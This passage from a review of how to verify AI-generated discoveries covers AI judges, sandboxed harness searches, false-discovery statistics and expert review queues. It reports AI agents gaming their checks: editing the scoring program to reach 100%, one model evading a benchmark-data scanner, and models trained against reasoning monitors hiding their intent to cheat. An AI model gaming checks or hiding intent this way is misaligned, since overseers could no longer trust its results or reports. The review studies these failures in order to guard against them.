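| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The second agent rejected about 17% of the stronger model's programs with the database and 8% without it. It rejected none of the weaker model's programs. Without inspection, some of the stronger model's programs scored above 10 billion. Such scores are impossible because the circles can't cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88. The researchers removed every score above 3 before comparing the results.

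Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Their table doesn't support this, because the best valid score with inspection was the same in one comparison and lower in the other. Inspection also used part of the budget, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs. The weaker model wrote only 3% to 8% fewer, so its lower scores may be mostly chance.

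The experiment had little room to show a benefit from inspection, because the searches without it had already matched AlphaEvolve's score of 2.6358 on this problem. Ishibashi and colleagues also didn't compare the second agent's verdicts with people's, so it may have rejected some legitimate programs and missed some exploits.

Vesper therefore shows that a search can produce many exploits, but it doesn't show that inspecting each program improves the search's results. A simpler check might also have been enough for this task, since a few lines of code can calculate from the circles' positions and radii whether any of them overlap or extend outside the square.

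### How independent is a second model?

An AI judge adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time.

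Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity corrects for the models' accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own.

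Suppose one model answers a set of questions, a second model answers them independently, and the system accepts an answer only if the two match. Suppose also that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first got wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, 30% of the first model's wrong answers pass. If they give the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions, about 17% pass.

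Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier and mostly measured mistakes in answering questions. A model may recognize a mistake in someone else's work that it would have made itself, so these figures don't directly measure a judge's error rate. But Iyengar's more recent results on MATH problems suggest that judges share many errors.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. EvilGenie's judges were given the problem and the program but not the test cases. One of the flawed problems included a test with a wrong answer, and GPT-5's two missed cases were both programs written to match that answer. To a judge without the test, such a program looks like an honest mistake. All seven judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, missed at least two cases on the flawed problems. An eighth judge with the same information probably wouldn't have helped much, but showing the judges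 the tests might have.

These results suggest that using a judge from another model family is better than asking the same model again, but probably not by as much as people might hope. Adding a different kind of check would usually be better, such as running the program on new inputs, counting the tokens it kept or replaying a proof. However, if a language model wrote the new check, it can contain that model's misunderstanding of the task.

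Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, use an AI judge to reject changes to a program that fit only the tasks used in the search. To measure the judge's accuracy, they planned to insert 11 kinds of such changes into five real programs, along with four kinds of harmless changes that look suspicious. They would then compare a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the program with one from another family. They don't report how many changes either judge caught.

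As a useful precaution, they don't show the judge the failure that a change was meant to fix. They say a judge that sees a real failure can justify any change that addresses it, and ends up accepting everything.

### Keeping the search away from the checker

Developers can also prevent some exploits by limiting what the generator can access. The Harmony Harness project has the clearest test of this. A *harness* is the software that turns a language model into an agent, including its instructions, its tools and the code that determines what it does next. In this project, a model repeatedly rewrote a coding agent's harness to make the agent write working programs that resisted known attacks.

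Yu and colleagues ran every evaluation in an isolated container that had no network connection and did not include the held-out tasks. Their software also saved a copy of the scoring files before each round of edits and restored it afterwards, which undid any change to the scoring. When they removed the container and the restoration step, the agent edited the scoring program and got 100% on every measure.

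The researchers compared results with and without the restrictions, but they removed both restrictions at once and don't say how many times they tried this. The comparison shows that an agent may rewrite its scoring program if nothing stops it, and that restoring the files keeps this from working.

The restrictions didn't prevent every false success. In another version of the project, the model that rewrote the harness could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as the old one. All the protections were in place, and isolation protected the scorer's files, but the search still produced a harness with a perfect score on 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original. The researchers inspected the agent's code and found that it wasn't secure.

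*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used similar restrictions to compare how well nine models could improve a harness. Each model had up to 20 rounds and could study the results of 160 practice tasks, including the expected answers, but it could change only the harness and a scratch folder. When the agent tried a task, it received a read-only copy of the harness, an empty workspace and the task without its answer. The researchers ran 448 held-out tasks only after the model had finished, and never showed it the results.

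Some tasks required web searches, so an agent could have found the benchmark's answers online. The researchers scanned the material it retrieved for known signs of benchmark data and gave a score of zero to any attempt with a confirmed match. An AI system then read the complete record of every run to check whether the agent had tried to avoid the scanner. It found that one model, MiniMax M3, had done so, and the researchers also scored the affected attempts as zero.

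Here, a second check found an evasion that a list of known patterns had missed. This doesn't show how many other evasions got past both checks. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once and don't report any runs without the restrictions, so their evidence is their own report that the system they built worked as intended.

A third project, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), applied three AI search systems to ten research problems in computer performance, such as scheduling cloud jobs and dividing work among processors. The researchers advise testing programs on varied cases and restricting edits to prevent reward hacking. They also recommend giving the search only the function it should improve and a few essential helpers, partly because it otherwise wastes time adjusting irrelevant parts of the simulator.

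Some of their evaluators also impose conditions that a good score can't override. A cloud schedule counts only if every job meets its deadline, and a program that reorders a table to speed up a language model must not remove any rows or columns. The second rule is similar to the token count that the cache researchers added after their search found the flaw.

In the cloud project, the search received feedback from only 30% of the recorded workloads, to reduce overfitting. The final program saved 6% more on average than the best published method, but Cheng and colleagues calculated this on the full set of workloads, including the 30% used in the search. Although their best programs matched or beat human designs on most of the problems, this doesn't show how much the limits on editing contributed.

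Limits on what an agent may edit work only if software enforces them, as the longer cache search showed. In the Harmony Harness project, software undoes any change outside the permitted folders. It also checks that a new harness still contains all of its parent's built-in tests, because deleting a failing test is the easiest way to get past it.

### How much of a search's progress is real?

Harmony Harness also shows how misleading the score that guides a search can be. Yu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones on tasks from SecRepoBench, in which an agent must fill in missing code in a real project without leaving a known security flaw. Each method used 30 tasks to improve its harness. The researchers then tested each final harness on 30 new tasks with the same kinds of flaws and 30 with different kinds. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of tasks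 on which the code resisted the attack.

| Method | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, same kinds of flaws | New tasks, different kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-harness, rewarded for working code | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
| Meta-harness, rewarded for security | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Meta-harness, rewarded for both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rewarded for both | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
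| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

A single task is worth 3.3 points, so none of the earlier methods clearly improved security on new tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the largest gain of the four during its search, but none of that gain carried over to new tasks. Most of the methods' gains disappeared even on new tasks with the same kinds of flaws, although Yu and colleagues emphasize how poorly the gains carried over to different kinds.

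Some of these harnesses had details of the practice tasks written into their instructions. One version from the Darwin Gödel Machine was written as if every flaw were a particular memory error in code that decodes text. Another included a series of repairs that made sense only if the program was writing outside its allotted memory. These assumptions held for enough of the 30 tasks to raise the score.

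Luck can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a search tries 15 equally good harnesses, each with a 50% chance of succeeding on any task. If it tests them on 30 tasks and keeps the top scorer, that harness's score will be about 16 points too high on average. The real noise was probably smaller, because the researchers averaged three runs and used the same tasks each time. But noise can be hard to notice. In Evo-Bench, a model tested three identical copies of a harness on 160 tasks, and the scores varied by 2.2 points.

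The held-out scores are good evidence that the earlier methods' gains were mostly not real. The evidence that Harmony Harness is better comes from its own builders, who tested it on a small number of tasks. The builders chose the final harness without using the held-out scores and found smaller but similar gains on a second benchmark.

### Why a held-out test wears out

Held-out tests work because the search hasn't adapted to them. If people repeatedly use the same test to decide what to keep, the search gradually adapts to it.

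If a search produces 1,000 programs that each have a true success rate of 50%, any one of them will typically score within two or three points of that rate on 450 held-out tasks. But if the developers test all 1,000 and keep the highest scorer, it will score about 58% on those tasks and around 50% on new ones. The held-out score is inflated because the developers used those tasks to choose the program, even though the tasks weren't used to create it.

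The same thing can happen more slowly when researchers test a method, change it, test it again and publish the best version, whether a person or a program chooses that version.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. Then, as an analyst might, they picked attributes that seemed related to the label in the training data and kept those that showed the same relationship in the held-out data. About 500 attributes passed both checks by chance. A predictor that combined 500 of them was right about 63% of the time on the held-out records but would be right only 50% of the time on new ones.

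Each attribute had only a tiny accidental relationship with the label, but combining 500 of them produced a substantial false result.

Their solution puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst asks for a result, such as a predictor's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, the program returns only the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a set margin, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Each noisy result uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data. With this method, the analyst in the example learned that the predictor was no better than chance.

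The method has mathematical guarantees, and with enough data it can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. An AI search could use it in much the same way, with the agent told only whether its held-out score roughly matched its practice score. A simpler option is to run the held-out tasks once, at the end, as Evo-Bench did.

Neither option protects against a flaw that affects both sets of tests. For example, the cache programs that kept every token would have scored just as well on new questions, so the program in the reusable holdout would have found matching scores and given no warning.

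### What happens when a check becomes part of training?

A check can lose its effectiveness even faster if developers train a model to satisfy it. For example, some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to see whether the model took a shortcut. If training penalizes shortcuts mentioned in this reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

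In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in hidden shortcuts.

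Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This evidence comes from an accident in one company's training, but OpenAI researchers had tested the idea deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding model during training whenever an AI monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but hid its intention from the monitor.

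Developers can still use the reasoning to find a flaw and repair the test or the scoring program, which removes the shortcut without teaching the model to hide it. Another possibility is to use judges like EvilGenie's, which read the final program instead of the model's reasoning. But a model trained against such a judge might learn to write cheating programs that look honest, much as the agent trained on Gaia2 learned to overwhelm its judge. EvilGenie measured its judges on agents that hadn't trained against them, so the judges' good results may not hold when their verdicts are used as a reward.

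## Can the share of false discoveries be kept below a set limit?

Held-out tests, AI judges and isolation remove some false discoveries, but they don't measure how many are left. Statisticians have methods that keep the expected share of false discoveries below a limit chosen in advance, such as 10%. These methods can work for AI searches too, but they depend on assumptions that a search can easily violate, and they often reject many real discoveries.

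### Ten candidates at once

A *p-value* is the probability that a candidate with no real effect would do at least this well by luck. Suppose ten candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.07, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. If we accept every candidate with a p-value below 0.05, we accept five. But even if none of the ten had a real effect, this rule would have a 40% chance of accepting at least one.

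The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the cutoff becomes 0.005, and only two pass. This keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%, which is very strict for a large screen. With 200,000 compounds, the cutoff would be 0.00000025, and many real hits would fail to meet it.

In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the expected share of false acceptances. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own cutoff. For a 5% limit, the cutoff is 0.05 times the rank divided by the number of candidates. The procedure accepts the last candidate that meets its cutoff and every candidate ranked before it.

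| Rank | p-value | Cutoff for this rank | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.025 | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.030 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

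The last four candidates also miss their cutoffs, so the procedure keeps four. With a cutoff of 0.020, ten wrong candidates would produce 0.2 false acceptances on average, which is 5% of the four kept.

A compound screen can use the same reasoning, with p-values based on how far each reading lies outside the normal scatter. In the Rtt109 screen, the roughly 300 inactive compounds expected to pass by chance would make up 19% of the 1,587 hits. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations would reduce the expected number of inactive compounds that pass to about 50. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, that cutoff would meet a 5% limit if at least 1,050 compounds still passed.

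This only limits flukes. An aggregator really does slow the enzyme, so its p-value is tiny and the procedure keeps it.

### Choosing compounds from a model's predictions

Sometimes a chemist has only a model's predictions about untested candidates. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) describes a method for this case called *conformal selection*. It works with any prediction model, but it needs compounds whose activity is known and that weren't used to train the model.

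For each new compound, the method counts the known inactive compounds that the model scored higher. It adds one to this count and divides by the number of known compounds plus one. The result serves as a p-value for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 known compounds and 10,000 new ones, and four of the known compounds are inactive but score above a cutoff. The p-value at the cutoff is 5/1,001, or about 0.005, so the chemist should expect about 50 of the new compounds to be inactive and still score above it. If 500 new compounds score above the cutoff, about 10% of them will be false discoveries.

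Jin and Candès tried this on 41,127 compounds from an HIV screen, about 3% of them active. They first tried a shortcut, which was to calibrate the model's statements to be correct for 90% of compounds and pick those it confidently labeled active. About 80% of the picks were false, because the 90% was an average over all the compounds and said little about the few that the model picked. Conformal selection did what it promised. These are averages over 100 random divisions of the data, with about 8,000 compounds to choose from each time:

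| Limit on the false share | False share achieved | Compounds picked | Active compounds found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41% |

At the 10% limit, the method missed 92% of the active compounds. Jin and Candès used a small neural network with very little training, and a better model would probably find more. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the method's p-values also tend to be larger than necessary, which makes the method cautious, and proposes a replacement meant to find more good candidates.

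A short list that is 90% right may be ideal for a chemist who can afford only 30 tests, but it would be a poor choice for someone who needs to find most of the active compounds.

### What changes when the search adapts

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the complete list of p-values before it accepts any candidate. But an AI agent usually tests candidates one at a time, uses each result to choose the next, and stops when one looks good.

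An ordinary test can exceed its stated error rate if an agent keeps testing until it gets a significant result. If an agent tests a wrong hypothesis on up to 20 separate datasets and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it has a 64% chance of accepting the hypothesis, compared with 5% for a single test.

Reusing data causes a similar problem. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated a search that could choose among 64 variants of a candidate, none of them a real improvement. A variant fixed before the test data arrived passed 0.05% of the time. When the search chose the variant that did best on the test data and judged it on the same data, 3.8% passed, about 73 times as many. When it used fresh data for the final judgment, the rate fell to 0.06%. The search can therefore adapt freely, provided that each decision uses new evidence.

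Many of the newer methods replace p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is wrong. It is like the payout from a $1 bet, at fair odds, that the candidate is right. If the candidate is wrong, the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is right.

A bettor can stake the winnings from one test on the next, so the e-values multiply. As long as each new bet is fair given everything seen so far, choosing when to stop gives the bettor no advantage. E-values therefore suit an agent that decides whether to continue testing as results come in.

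The disadvantage of e-values is that they usually require stronger evidence than p-values. One common conversion from a p-value is *e* = 0.5/√*p*. With this formula, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

### Trying to refute one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test a single hypothesis in several ways. One AI agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, and another writes code to test it on existing data. The system multiplies the e-values from these tests and accepts the hypothesis if their product reaches 10, which should limit false acceptances to 10%.

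In one example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal:

| Evidence examined | p-value | Running total of the e-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical contact between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity in different tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Common variants that change the gene's activity | None | None |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

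The first test found nothing, so POPPER halved the running total. The third test gave no p-value, but the final figure implies that POPPER halved the total again. The fourth result was strong enough to raise the total above 10.

The team measured false acceptances by shuffling the data to remove any real relationships. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses in three collections, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Nine biologists and statisticians did about as well on one of the collections but took nearly ten times as long.

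These error rates depended on the language models as well as the statistics. A test is evidence only if its result bears on the hypothesis, so POPPER uses another model to reject irrelevant tests. Without this step, the false acceptance rate rose to between 13% and 34%. When a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the whole system, the rate reached 78% in one collection. Replacing the e-values with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gave rates between 17% and 31%.

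POPPER limits the false pass rate but not the false discovery rate. If 10 of 1,000 proposed hypotheses were true, accepting 10% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones would give 99 false discoveries and six true ones. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work.

### Testing a list of claims

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, limit the share of false discoveries in a whole list. They study AI agents that look for patterns in another model's behavior, such as dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Several existing methods let the agent decide what it had discovered, and roughly 40% to 95% of those claims were false.

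In the team's first, simple safeguard, the agent uses half its allotted queries to look for patterns and the other half to test each claim on fresh queries. A procedure called e-BH then chooses which claims to keep. It resembles Benjamini-Hochberg but uses e-values, and its guarantee holds however the claims depend on one another. With 20 claims and a 10% limit, a claim needs an e-value of at least 200 to be accepted alone, but ten claims can all be accepted if each has an e-value of at least 20.

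This brought the false share down to around 10% on average, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries. However, on a task about whether image models draw too many right-handed people, 29% of one method's accepted claims were still false. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of these claims were too loosely worded to test properly.

The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries. Ordinary e-BH requires a maximum number of claims to be set in advance, and a high maximum makes every claim harder to accept. DISCO counts only the claims the agent has tested. To keep this valid, its standard version shows the agent only a rough level of evidence for each claim while the agent decides what to test next, and stops testing a claim after a few rounds. DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run, compared with a little over four for a similar method that fixed the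 maximum, and only about 1% of the claims DISCO accepted were false.

A simpler rule that tested each claim separately, without adjusting for the number of claims, also had a false share of about 1% on these tasks. But it exceeded its limit in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The language models probably guessed patterns well enough that a large share of the claims tested were true, which makes almost any reasonable test look reliable.

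Madras and colleagues had no list of true behaviors to compare the claims with, so they judged the claims by retesting each one on 100 new queries. A claim could pass this test and still fail on queries phrased differently.

### When can an AI search stop?

POPPER and DISCO can collect new evidence about each claim. In many AI searches, however, the only evidence available during a run is the checker's score, and the search is adapting to that score. Hegazy and colleagues designed a four-step method for this situation.

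The developers first run the search many times and use the slow reference test to label each round's proposal as right or wrong. They use one group of runs to calculate e-values and a separate group for calibration.

**2. Give each new proposal an e-value.** The method looks at the checker's latest scores and estimates how many times more common such scores are among right proposals than among wrong ones. Call this ratio *L*. It calculates the same ratio for the *n* wrong proposals from the same round of the past runs. The e-value is

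*e* = (*n* + 1)*L* / (*L* + *L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ).

Suppose 99 past runs had a wrong proposal in round 12, each with a ratio of 1, and the new proposal in round 12 has a ratio of 11. Its e-value is 100 × 11/110 = 10. If the new proposal is also wrong, it is just one of 100 wrong proposals from that round. The formula gives those 100 an average e-value of 1, so the expected e-value of a wrong proposal is at most 1.

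It is important to compare proposals with those from the same round of past runs, because by round 12 the search may have become better at producing wrong answers that score high. If that also happened in past runs, a high score in round 12 will count for less than it would have in round 1.

**3. Choosing which proposals to accept.** The method divides the error limit among the rounds. If a 10% limit is split equally among 50 rounds, a proposal accepted alone needs an e-value of at least 500, two need at least 250 each, and five need at least 100 each. A proposal that fell short earlier can therefore be accepted later, once enough others have high enough e-values. The guarantee holds regardless of how the proposals depend on one another or when the search stops.

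**4. Loosen the rule as far as the past runs allow.** Step 3 is very cautious. With 100 past runs, the formula can't give an e-value above 101, so no proposal could reach 500. The method therefore replays the second group of past runs with easier thresholds and measures the highest false share each run reaches before it stops. It chooses the easiest thresholds that keep the average of these below the limit, with an allowance for the new run, whose labels are unknown. An easier threshold doesn't always cause more errors, because it may let the search stop on a right answer before a wrong one appears. Hegazy and colleagues had to develop a new calibration method to handle this. If the method can't find a safe setting, the rule accepts nothing.

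The method was first tested on an artificial search in which the checker gradually shifts its rewards from the right target to a wrong one nearby. With the limit set at 10%, the share of false discoveries was 8.2%.

In their more realistic protein experiment, the task was to design a protein around a fixed piece with a known shape. In each of 30 rounds, a generator produced eight structures, another model produced eight amino-acid sequences for each, and ESMFold predicted how the sequences would fold. The best-scoring design became the starting point for half of the next round's structures. The team later used AlphaFold 3 to evaluate the best design from every round. They made 300 runs with each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, and tested the rule on one run at a time, using 199 others for the e-values and 100 for calibration.

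As the team raised the limit from 5% to 20%, the rule returned more designs, and a larger share of them were false. Letting it return up to five or ten designs instead of one increased the number returned but barely changed the false share. The team counted the designs the rule returned but not the good ones it passed over, so the experiment shows that strict limits reduce discoveries but not what proportion is lost.

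The choice of tasks probably made the problem easier. The 300 runs came from ten design tasks, each with 30 different lengths for the surrounding protein, so for nearly every run, the past runs included 29 very similar ones. A completely new task would be a harder test. The method also needed many labels. AlphaFold 3 had to evaluate 9,000 designs for each generator, which is worthwhile only if the developers plan to run the same kind of search many more times.

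The limit applies to the average over all runs, and a run that returns nothing counts as having no false discoveries. If the rule returns a single design in half of the runs and nothing in the rest, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of the returned designs to be wrong.

### Protecting the good runs

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses similar statistics to limit the chance of the opposite mistake, which is flagging a run as likely to fail when it would have succeeded. The method monitors an agent as it works, so that the user can stop flagged runs early and save compute.

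The method also starts with labeled past runs. After each step, it estimates how much more typical the checker's scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that few successful past runs would have triggered the alarm at any step. Because the threshold is based on the highest estimate in each of those runs, the method can check a new run after every step without exceeding its guaranteed limit on false alarms.

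On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit at 40%. E-valuator flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failures. A 40% cutoff on the checker's raw scores caught 84% of the failures but also flagged 60% of the successful runs.

These rates don't limit the share of wrong answers among runs that finish without an alarm. About 24% of those runs are wrong if half of all runs succeed, and 74% if only a tenth do. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could reverse the method to limit the share of failures that don't trigger the alarm (the false pass rate).

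| Method | What it limits | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal selection | False share of the picks | Labeled candidates like the new ones |
| POPPER | Chance of accepting a false hypothesis | Relevant tests with valid p-values |
| DISCO | False share of the claims | Fresh queries for each claim |
| Hegazy and colleagues' rule | False share of the accepted proposals | Labeled past runs like the new one |
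| E-valuator | Chance of flagging a good run | Labeled past runs like the new one |

### When the past doesn't resemble the present

Conformal selection, E-valuator and the stopping rule all assume that the labeled cases and the new one are *exchangeable*. Roughly, this means that someone who saw them all in random order could not tell which one was new. The assumption holds if all the compounds are sampled at random from one library. It fails if chemists tested the most promising compounds first, or if they move to a new protein. In an AI search, changing the model, the prompt or the type of task could break it.

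The stopping rule can keep false discoveries within the limit even if the search exploits the checker, but only if it does so about as often, and in much the same way, as in the past runs. Suppose that in 5% of its runs, a newer model finds an exploit that no past run contained. The exploit gets excellent scores, so the rule accepts it every time. If the rule returns one answer per run, about 15% of runs could then end in a false discovery, despite a 10% limit. The developers would get no warning, because they don't have labels for the new runs.

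POPPER and DISCO need fresh evidence but not labeled past runs. POPPER's design agent gets only the names and descriptions of the data before it chooses a test. This restriction doesn't help if the language model's training data already revealed which tests would succeed on the same public data.

The pieces of evidence must also be separate. In another of Guo's simulations, groups of observations were nearly copies of one another. Counting each observation as new evidence led to a false pass 73% of the time, compared with about 1% when each group was counted once. Running 100 almost identical software tests creates the same problem.

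### When the reference is wrong too

All these methods identify errors by comparing answers with some reference. If the reference also accepts a wrong answer, that answer is counted as a true discovery and doesn't count toward the limit on false discoveries.

In Guo's main simulation, a search could make changes that helped on both a development test and a second test, or changes that helped on the development test but hurt on the second. A statistical rule correctly limited false improvements on the development test, but 62% of the improvements it accepted failed the full standard, which required a gain on both tests.

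Guo's method uses the weakest e-value from all the tests, so it requires strong evidence from every test. This protects against a flaw in one test if another test exposes it. In 5,000 simulated searches, the method accepted no false improvements, but it accepted only 20% to 25% of the real ones, compared with 46% for the rule that used the development test alone. Guo says the guarantee doesn't extend to conditions left out of the tests.

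If *L* is the limit and *r* is the share of reference-approved candidates that are wrong, the actual share of false discoveries can be as high as *L* + (1 − *L*)*r*. If the limit is 10% and about a fifth of reference-approved candidates are wrong, this maximum is about 28%. Lowering the limit to 1% reduces the maximum only to about 21%.

In the protein experiment, a design that passes both ESMFold and AlphaFold 3 counts as a success even if the real protein would never fold that way. Labeling more runs with AlphaFold 3 wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would add more examples of such designs labeled "right", making the method more likely to accept the next one.

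The same would happen with a chemical artifact. If the cruzain team had labeled compounds using the test without detergent, most of the 14,243 aggregators would have counted as real inhibitors, and a list that met a 10% limit on false discoveries could have been almost entirely aggregators.

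## How should limited expert review be used?

When no automated check is reliable enough, experts have to decide which candidates are right. AI systems now produce candidates much faster than experts can review them, so the experts' time limits how many discoveries they can confirm.

### A queue of 38,000 possible flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidate flaws and judge whether they are real, and the project's maintainers then receive a report. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for November 2:

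| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

About a month earlier, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. In that time, candidates increased by nearly 9,000 and reviews by a few hundred.

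Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed and lists 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. This backlog doesn't measure false reports, because a maintainer may have confirmed a flaw without repairing it yet, or may not have read the report. The 217 also undercounts repairs. Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, including those 217, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*.

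The ledger lists roughly 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that match another of Anthropic's own findings. These duplicates waste reviewers' time, but they aren't false discoveries. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the ledger for the security company VulnCheck, treats them more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. That reading conflicts with Anthropic's definition.

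The firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed. The rate may be lower among the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. It also counts a real bug as confirmed even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

Maintainers can reach very different verdicts. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were published, VulnCheck counted 19 that the project had rejected as not being vulnerabilities, six it had confirmed as low severity and nine it had yet to assess. Some of the 19 may still describe ordinary bugs, and results from one project can't establish a rate for others. But maintainers had to spend time on each rejected report.

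Other searches have similar backlogs. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs that the security firm has reported to 70 open-source projects. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes are waiting. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, after attempting about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

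### How many reviews does one valid result cost?

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many candidates experts must review, on average, to find one valid result. As before, π is the share of candidates that are right, and *a* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong ones that the checker accepts. Experts see only what the checker accepts, so

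reviews per valid result = [*a*π + *f*(1 − π)] / *a*π = 1 + *f*(1 − π) / *a*π.

The 1 is the valid result itself, and the rest is the number of wrong candidates that reach the experts along with it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are valid and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of those:

| Share of invalid candidates rejected | Valid ones to review | Invalid ones to review | Reviews per valid result |
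| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 95 | 3,960 | 43 |
| 90% | 95 | 990 | 11 |
| 99% | 95 | 99 | 2 |

Without a checker, experts would need 100 reviews to find each valid result. If the checker rejects 90% of invalid candidates instead of 60%, experts have three-quarters fewer of them to read.

A better filter helps much less when most candidates are right. The firms that review Anthropic's candidates need only 1.06 reviews per real flaw, so even a perfect filter would save them about 6% of their work. They need more reviewers or a better way to decide which candidates to review first.

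The number of reviews per valid result can also be a misleading target. A checker that rejected 99% of the invalid candidates would bring this number down to three even if it also rejected 50 of the 100 valid ones. Accuracy is also a poor target, because a checker that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid candidates rejected, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

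The formula assumes that every review takes the same effort and that the expert is always right. In practice, a subtle mistake in a long proof may take far longer to find than an obvious one.

### Looking for one specific error

Many AI judges read a whole solution and then accept or reject it. Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVerify that divides the work between two components:

1. A *proposer* reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter. It can always see the full text. At each stage it lists specific errors and explains why each one might invalidate the solution.
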